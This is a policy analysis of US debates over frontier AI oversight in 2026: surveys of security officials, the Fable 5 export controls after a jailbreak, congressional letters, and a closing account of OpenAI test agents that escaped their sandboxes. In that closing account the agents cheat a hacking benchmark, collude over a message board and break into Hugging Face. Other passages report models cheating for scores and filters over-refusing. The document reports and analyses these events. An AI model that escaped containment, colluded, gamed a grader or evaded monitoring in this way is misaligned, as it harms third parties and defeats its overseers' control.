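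Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that a "broad mandate for guardrails" coexists with low confidence in the institutions that would have to provide them. The low confidence is better supported than the mandate, although the evidence for it is largely written comments. Respondents said there was no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. They also said the government trails the technology by months and can't test AI systems for itself. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Almost none of the 42 people who answered a section on nuclear systems thought the government was prepared to manage AI in them.

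### Who answered, and when

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 for a completed survey. IST acknowledges that this probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. People who consider AI overhyped had little reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions, and 85% of the respondents work on AI risks or opportunities as part of their jobs. The results therefore describe the views of AI specialists within the security establishment. Those views are still useful because these specialists write the threat assessments and sit on the working groups. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

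The cyber section needs particular care because its 42 respondents may not have been mostly cybersecurity experts, as the authors describe them. Only 16% of the survey's participants listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise, which is about 18 people if that figure covers all participants.

Anonymity made the survey possible. Co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that many respondents were serving in the government at the time and that her institute had found such people very hard to reach. But the published results do not separate serving officials from former ones, or Republicans from Democrats. They also do not show how many respondents now work for an AI company or a group that campaigns against one.

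The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy group, supported the survey and worked on it as a partner. FLI hosts the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers want to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and two of the four came from the Forecasting Research Institute. There is no sign that FLI altered the data. But the word "mandatory" in the press release errs in the direction an advocacy group would like, which is a good reason to use the report's own numbers.

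The survey opened three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. They would probably have raised the estimates for loss of control, so the survey may understate how worried respondents were by the fall.

IST says in its press release that the anonymous answers showed a consensus for mandatory regulation, but that this has not led to broad public calls for it. Fear of speaking out may explain some of that. A simpler explanation is that there was no consensus, since the 42 people in the cyber section divided almost evenly among three kinds of rule.

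### Former officials in their own names

Former officials who write publicly are equally divided over what the government should do. Jen Easterly, who ran CISA under Biden, welcomed Trump's testing order two days after he signed it. She thinks the United States has more of a software quality problem than a cybersecurity problem. Companies prioritized speed and convenience when they built the software that runs hospitals, banks and water systems, and left it full of flaws. A model that can find those flaws at scale gives whoever uses it first a great advantage.

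In *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.*, Easterly (2026) gives two reasons why an executive order is not enough. First, companies are most tempted to skip a voluntary review when competition is fiercest, which may be when the government most needs to see the model. Second, an order lasts only as long as the administration behind it, as Biden's did. She wants Congress to require safety testing, secure development practices and deployment controls, but only for the most advanced models. She answers the complaint that this would slow the country down against China by arguing that a powerful model released without access controls is a "global" asset, not an American one.

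Easterly compares such models to pathogens, certain chemicals and nuclear materials, where the government needs to know who has them and why. The comparison works fairly well for a model that customers reach over the internet, because the developer can check who they are, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can copy. It also supports stricter regulation than she asks for. A laboratory generally needs permission to hold the most dangerous pathogens, which is closer to licensing than to a duty to test.

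Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects licensing. In April, he argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos had made a hands-off policy unlikely to work. But he could not see how one licensing body would cover every risk from a general-purpose technology, or withstand pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He thinks a government takeover would be worse. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and a state project might not be able to employ them. He would leave much of the checking to private organizations. A month later, in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), Ball joined Ben Buchanan in calling for compulsory audits and warned that Washington lacked urgency.

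Richard Danzig, President Clinton's Navy secretary, sees getting the government to use AI as the urgent task. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview, he said that AI can both defend and attack software, so the country that masters it first can repair its own systems and plant exploits in an opponent's. He considered this advantage large but "perishable". His argument, made nine months before Mythos, supports early government access to new models much more than it supports rules that would delay those models.

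Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, wants far stricter control. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he argues that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. He points out that private companies may not build or sell nuclear weapons, yet may develop a technology that one of their own chief executives compares to weaponizable nuclear material. The difficulty, as Ball had already noted, is that frontier models are both weapons and ordinary business software.

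While these writers mostly worry about what people or governments will do with AI, Paul Christiano, head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026, worries about the models themselves. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He would probably slow development now so that governments and companies can stop later if they must.

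Christiano's view is closer to the safety advocates' view than to that of most security officials. When IST asked its respondents for the top three AI threats to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

### A small chance of a vast loss

Some of the case for government action holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. If there were a 1% chance of AI causing an accident or attack that killed 10 million people, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives. A testing law that cut the chance to 0.9% would save 10,000 lives on average. That would justify a good deal of expense and delay, even for someone who is 99% sure no such disaster will happen.

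In the foreword to the IST survey, retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, recall that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. IST asked its respondents to make a similar judgment about acceptable risk. Their most common answer was less than 1%, as one would expect from people who weigh the size of a loss as well as its probability.

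The "one percent doctrine" is a more troubling precedent. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists might be helping al-Qaeda. He said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as though it were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind named a 2006 book after the remark. Critics saw the same reasoning in the case for invading Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The Right Questions' policy podcast episode *The 1% Trap* (2026) uses the doctrine to show how powerful people can justify expansive policies by pointing to unlikely disasters.

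Cheney's doctrine differs from the expected-loss argument, though people easily confuse them. The calculation above gives a 1% risk one-fiftieth the weight of a 50% risk of an equally large loss. Cheney's rule treats both as certainties, so it gives an official with ten threats and a limited budget no way to choose among them. There is surely at least a 1% chance that unrestrained development ends in catastrophe, and at least a 1% chance that restraint lets China gain a decisive military lead, so the rule would also require the government to slow AI development down and speed it up at the same time.

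The expected-loss argument avoids that problem but needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers any number a wild guess. Some of the estimates are for human extinction, and others are for the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Most of IST's respondents put the chance of extinction over the next 50 years below 1%. Depending on the estimate used, the expected-loss argument can justify anything from doing very little to stopping all development.

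Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends studying how disasters could happen instead of estimating the probability of doom. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment, find that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the useful remedies are less sweeping than either side expects. This is good advice for cyberattacks. Easterly makes her whole case without citing probabilities, because the flaws and the attackers already exist. Loss of control is harder to treat this way because there is no record of past takeovers to study, so any decision about it, including doing nothing, involves a guess.

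A drastic remedy needs a better guess about the risk than a mild one does. Even an uncertain 1% estimate is enough to support a month of testing, which is a small burden compared with 100,000 expected deaths. A permanent halt would also give up the benefits of AI, and more than half of the people who answered IST's question about those benefits mentioned better health and medicine. Justifying a halt therefore takes a much higher probability or strong evidence that nothing milder would work.

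### China's chips and the Pentagon's contracts

Many security professionals would raise China first. On June 17, two weeks after Trump signed the testing order, 22 policy specialists and former officials wrote to congressional leaders of both parties. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) contains their five proposals for the annual defense bill. They argued that frontier models require the most advanced chips, that the United States leads in these chips, and that China is eroding that lead in several ways.

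Each proposal would close one of those routes. Congress would review sales of advanced chips, as it does foreign arms sales. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and refuse access to Chinese entities, which can otherwise train models on American chips without importing any. Advanced chips would need a way to verify their location, to expose smuggling. The US government would press its allies to match American limits on the lithography machines that China uses to make its own chips. It would also sanction foreign companies that copied American models through distillation, an idea the House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed in April.

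Even if Congress adopted all five measures, American models would be no safer, and a US company could still release one without testing it. But the signers included the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both want safeguards on American developers, as well as an analyst from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Chris McGuire, who later criticized the secrecy of the White House testing framework, also signed. Easterly supports tighter chip controls too. Denying China chips seems to be the measure that the most factions can accept, partly because it requires so little of the companies that build the models.

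National security professionals agree less about negotiating with Beijing. In the IST survey, 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and only 10% were opposed, though some doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the fact that AI can greatly amplify a state's power. Hamza Chaudhry, FLI's national security lead, favors raising AI in direct talks with the Chinese government.

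Other former officials worried more about what their own government might do with AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over two uses that the company would not allow: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, more than two dozen former defense and intelligence officials, academics and technology policy leaders wrote to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* names former CIA director Michael Hayden among the signers. The group objected that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies under the influence of foreign adversaries. They also asked Congress to set clear rules for both uses.

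The signers said that Anthropic's limits were not fringe positions. They wrote that a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons was consistent with the laws of armed conflict, and that a ban on mass domestic surveillance had its basis in the Fourth Amendment. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a ban can be consistent with the laws of war without being required by them. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. The signers presumably wanted Congress to act because these requirements may not amount to a ban.

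The Pentagon also had a reasonable complaint. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, saying that the department had found itself dependent on a single provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation." It is strange for a private company to decide how the country fights. If Congress wrote the limits, they would apply to every supplier, and voters could hold somebody responsible for them.

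Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, agreed that the label was wrong and said lawmakers needed to think about how to monitor the military's use of AI. His criticism deserves some weight because he sits on the board of OpenAI, a competitor of the company he was defending. OpenAI had just signed a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk*.

Security professionals as a group are lukewarm about Anthropic's two limits. In the IST survey, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization and 52% a ban on AI in mass surveillance, the least popular limit on the list. Congress has likewise made more progress on nuclear weapons than on Anthropic's limits. Within a few months of the dispute, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group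 in the House introduced bills that would write restrictions like Anthropic's into law, but in July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved only a narrower provision, which bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The dispute also helped lead the administration to reconsider its opposition to AI rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

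### Relying on the companies for expertise

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, and it can happen without bribery. Suppose Congress tells an agency to restrict any model above a certain level of hacking ability. The agency has to measure that ability, and if it has too few people who know how, it will ask the developers. They will suggest tests that their own models handle well, or procedures that a smaller rival can't afford. The officials also need the companies' cooperation, which gives them a reason to avoid conflict with them.

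IST's respondents described senior officials without technical expertise and a policy community that struggles to tell hype from reality. One warned that companies could use this knowledge gap to put profit ahead of the public interest. Cybersecurity Dive made this fear of capture a central point of its coverage of the survey. Some respondents thought the government underestimated AI, while others complained that firms promise everything and then supply models that fail badly in security work.

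Commercial motives affect safety even when nobody lobbies. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) observes that private companies lead the development of frontier AI, so how they make money will influence how reliable and controllable their systems are. Weak agencies make this harder to correct. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. The phone calls that stopped the May signing are the clearest example of that openness.

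The former officials who speak out also tend to have ties to the companies. Buchanan advises Anthropic, Nakasone is on OpenAI's board, and Christiano is on the board of the foundation connected to OpenAI. Their arguments may still be right, and Nakasone's went against his company's interest. But the companies are competing with the government to hire the few people who understand these models well.

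Several respondents wanted the government to fund more research into AI's limits and to share information with companies. They opposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which they thought would deepen the government's dependence on a few firms. Shanahan and Reiner wanted to build more capacity to test models, both inside and outside the government. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argued that advanced AI is no longer just commercial software and so needs independent oversight. Chaudhry, who called Congress slow, suggested looking for what the executive branch could do under its existing powers.

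Easterly's proposal depends more on government expertise than she acknowledges. If Congress required safety tests before the government had hired people to run them, the agency in charge would have to accept the companies' own results. The private audits that Ball and Buchanan favor would reduce the need for government experts, but if the developers choose and pay the auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may not get the next contract.

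## Lawmakers' letters to the White House and the case for a statute

Members of Congress cannot make a federal agency test a model or publish a finding unless they pass a law. In 2026 many of them wrote letters to the executive branch instead. These letters have no legal force, and it is unclear whether the administration replied in writing to the main ones. The letters are still a good guide to what Republicans and Democrats would ask for together, which was more often better coordination than new legislation.

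### A plan for the flaws that Mythos found

On May 13, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, 19 House Republicans and 16 House Democrats wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, signed first. The members worried mainly that existing procedures could not handle the number of flaws being reported. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

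The members were also worried about theft. Unauthorized users had reportedly gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, and the members expected China to try to steal or copy models like it. They also warned that general-purpose models might acquire new abilities in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or AI research before federal agencies could adjust.

Most of their seven requests were about fixing flaws. They wanted a plan for receiving, checking and ranking reports of flaws, help for infrastructure operators in installing patches, and a voluntary framework to give vetted defenders early access to new models. They asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in models' abilities, with briefings for Congress, and asked Cairncross to name any laws that stood in the way. They also asked whether the government had enough authority for "involuntary patching", which presumably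 means repairing a system without its owner's consent.

The members did not ask for a requirement that developers submit models for testing. That probably helps explain why members as far apart politically as Ro Khanna, a California progressive, and Gary Palmer, an Alabama conservative, signed the letter.

The members wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45. Trump signed his testing order less than three weeks after the letter, and its clearinghouse and early-access program resemble two of their requests. But the members had wanted CISA to lead the work on software flaws, and Trump chose the Treasury. The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, not the other abilities the members wanted agencies to monitor.

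### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block hacking requests. A person close to the company said the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said the jailbreak report had prompted the government's action, according to MLex (2026).

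Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing the license requirement for foreign users arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic could not reliably tell those users from American ones, so within hours it disabled Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts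 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky.

The government published no evidence, so outsiders could not settle the matter. Officials had some reason for concern, since safeguards were what separated Fable 5 from a kind of model that Anthropic had held back from wide release. But the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the problem.

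Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a rule on exports to military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he feared such users would get hold of the models. But as Harvard Law Review points out, his letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

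The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible but doubted that it applied to customers who use a model over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, a step that would have been unnecessary if existing law covered such use.

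More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order, and on June 23 the company Legion Legaltech challenged it in court. Members of Congress were more cautious. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) quotes Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, saying the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue. He also warned against taking the best tools away from American defenders. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he would withhold judgment until he heard the reasons.

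On June 18, two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They wanted to know what would have to happen before Commerce lifted the control and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that, by their reading, the 2018 act requires.

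On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with officials on standards and releases for future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

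Anthropic also added new filters to catch hacking requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that an older, weaker model would handle some routine coding work while the company refined them. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that its testing plan did not authorize mandatory approval of new models.

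The government had taken a leading product off the market and put it back without publishing a standard for either decision. Other developers could not tell from the episode how serious a jailbreak had to be before Commerce would act.

### CAISI's unpublished findings

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, S&P Global reported. But on June 9 the Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and the center had reportedly been told to stop publishing its test results. If CAISI did assess Fable 5, nobody outside the government could check its work.

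Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about these reports on June 26. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He was more concerned with competition than with holding the government to account. He argued that open findings help American researchers build on one another's work, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had alerted businesses to security flaws in its models. He accepted the NSA's larger role in testing and wanted the two agencies to work together.

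Budd's request left CAISI free to withhold details that would help attackers, such as how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The center could still publish its conclusions, and a finding that a Chinese model is insecure reveals little about American defenses. The administration does not seem to have taken the advice, since ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its assessments.

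### The argument for a statute

The most direct call for legislation came in August from five Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Adam Schiff of California, Mark Warner of Virginia, Chris Coons of Delaware and Mark Kelly of Arizona. They addressed their letter to six senior officials, including Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) appeared on August 4, the same day officials presented the secret testing framework to AI companies.

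In their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the senators allowed that the government might have had real security concerns about Fable 5, but they objected to how it had acted. They argued that if customers and allies could not predict when the government would cut off an American model, some would switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese AI lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June 12 order. They also noted that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help.

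Neither example proves much. A share price reflects investors' expectations, and customers may not have switched. The refusals came from the American companies' own safeguards. The senators suggested that AI companies were overcorrecting because they could not tell what the government wanted. Anthropic's settlement gives this some support, since its new filters diverted ordinary programming work along with hacking requests.

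The senators asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know what standard officials applied, which laws they relied on, which agencies made the decisions and how a company could contest one. They also asked how the administration recorded any model changes it had demanded informally. They wrote that, in the long run, a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

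A statute could have changed the June episode. Anthropic would have known before the launch what level of hacking ability, or what weakness in its safeguards, could lead to a suspension. Commerce would have had to show the company its evidence, decide by a deadline, and apply the same test to OpenAI. Anthropic would also have had a clearer obligation, since it could no longer have treated testing as a favor to the government.

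Anthropic wanted such a law. It complied with the June order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar process days earlier, with protections against political favoritism. The company had an interest in those protections because the Pentagon had already blacklisted it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, likewise concluded that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress needs to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

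But the June letter already had a statutory basis. The 2018 act includes procedures for emerging technologies, and Commerce relied on the provision for interim controls. A new AI law with an equally loose emergency clause would give companies about as much protection as they had on June 12. To restrain the government, the law would have to limit how long an emergency order lasts and let a court review it.

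### The case for discretion

Kessler presented the administration's position to the House committee. Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without the formal approval of other departments, so it can act quickly. He said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process. He did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

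There is a reasonable argument behind this. A newly discovered jailbreak may need a response within hours. The evidence may come from an intelligence source or a company's confidential report. If the government published a threshold, developers would know how to stay just below it. Officials with broad discretion can also respond to a danger Congress did not foresee. For example, a law written after Mythos might have covered only hacking, and not a model that could design a pathogen.

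A statute could let officials act as quickly as they did at their own discretion in June, when both models were offline the same evening. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately for ten days and require it to justify any longer suspension to a judge. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so they would have needed that justification. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The lack of written detail probably made the problem harder to fix.

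Secrecy worked less well, since Anthropic announced the order on the day it arrived and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16. The evidence stayed secret, but keeping it secret doesn't require unlimited discretion, because American courts already examine classified material behind closed doors in other national security cases.

Discretion also made the government's motives harder to trust. Angus King, a Maine independent who caucuses with the Democrats, told CyberScoop that he was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded to the export control by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. Officials may have acted purely on security grounds, but they had no published standard to prove it with. That seems a better argument for a statute than the senators' warning about Chinese competition,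 because it holds even if Commerce was right about Fable 5.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force that Trump announced on October 4. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, and Sacks takes part from outside the government.

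The force coordinates federal policy and is not a regulator. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites a Wall Street Journal account of the force's charter, which gives it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It will treat industry as mainly responsible for managing those risks. It is also reviewing how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Because those recommendations are meant to work under existing authorities, the force has little reason to propose the statute that the August signers wanted.

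The Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force coordinates the department's AI investigations and lawsuits and serves as its main contact with Clayton's group.

Rounds and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Clayton twice that fall. The committee announced the first letter, also addressed to Kratsios, on October 13 in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. They wanted CAISI to have the money and staff to write safety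 standards. They also wanted the center, the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently, supplemented by qualified outside testers.

The second letter, dated November 17, was about cyber defense, and the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published it in full. The senators cited AI agents that had entered bank customers' accounts without authorization and serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, software used by millions of websites. They also cited a wave of cyberattacks in Japan and a test in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China, though they acknowledged that the test did not establish malicious intent. The Japanese attacks are weak evidence too, because the senators did not say what part AI played in them.

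They asked the force to bring companies and agencies together to find and repair flaws quickly with AI, and to make sure that the AI agents doing this work are secure. NIST would write the standards, and CISA would help spread the tools to hospitals, utilities and small businesses. The senators also proposed a national "grand challenge" to shorten the time between finding a critical flaw and protecting against it. They modeled it partly on Operation Patchlight, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

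The 35 House members had cited the same proposal in May. Six months later, the government had issued an executive order and done some of what the House members asked, but Senators Cantwell and Rounds, who follow the subject closely, wrote that a coordinated national strategy was still missing.

The force's most concrete result so far came from its December 3 meeting with the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they accepted. By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee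 meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors partly meet Cantwell and Rounds's October request for outside checks. But the companies will hire them, and the standards due in January are internal, whereas the senators wanted NIST to develop federal standards. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the force's report is due around February 1, about a month after Democrats take control of Congress.

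## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the calls for oversight it prompted

Calls for outside checks on AI companies grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and reading the results. Hugging Face runs a platform where millions of developers share AI models and data, and it was not involved in the test.

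### How the agents got out

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by giving them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual safeguards for the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The sandboxes' only outside connection was to an internal service from which agents could install software packages.

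Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the agents rarely gave up. On July 8 one of them left a request for help in the package service, where other agents could read it. Agents began using the service as a message board to exchange ways to cheat. They also exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

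Most of these agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they already had the correct flag, which would have been enough to pass. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. The agents went on to attack another company because of this expected check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

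On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next two days, agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained some private data and the credentials for several internal systems. Some agents identified the attack as unauthorized in their written reasoning, and a few refused to join. One agent held back at first but continued after another posted "GO" on the message board.

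Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on July 13. It announced on July 16 that an AI agent had compromised its systems, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned back to the company's own network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert flagged unusual activity there on July 19. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, and the company disclosed its role the next day.

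The alert came nine days after the agents found the Hugging Face credentials and six days after Hugging Face shut them out. Lawmakers later described this as about a week in which OpenAI was unaware. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, so if the agents had stopped on July 13, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board during training and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On July 4 heavy agent activity crashed the package service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and hacking tests soon resumed. The people leading that response did not realize agents had been communicating with one another.

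OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate afterward, when it knew what to look for. An alarm also has to reach someone who can stop the test, and in May the testing continued after employees had seen the behavior.

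Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. By August 10 Anthropic had disclosed three tests in which Claude models breached other organizations' systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a fourth. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so, unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

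### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR took no payment, though the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

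The three reviewers worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. This was too much for them to read in full, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search and summarize the material, and they checked what they could by hand. The choice was awkward because some of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers acknowledged that the model made mistakes, some of which they did not catch for some time. To test whether their records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

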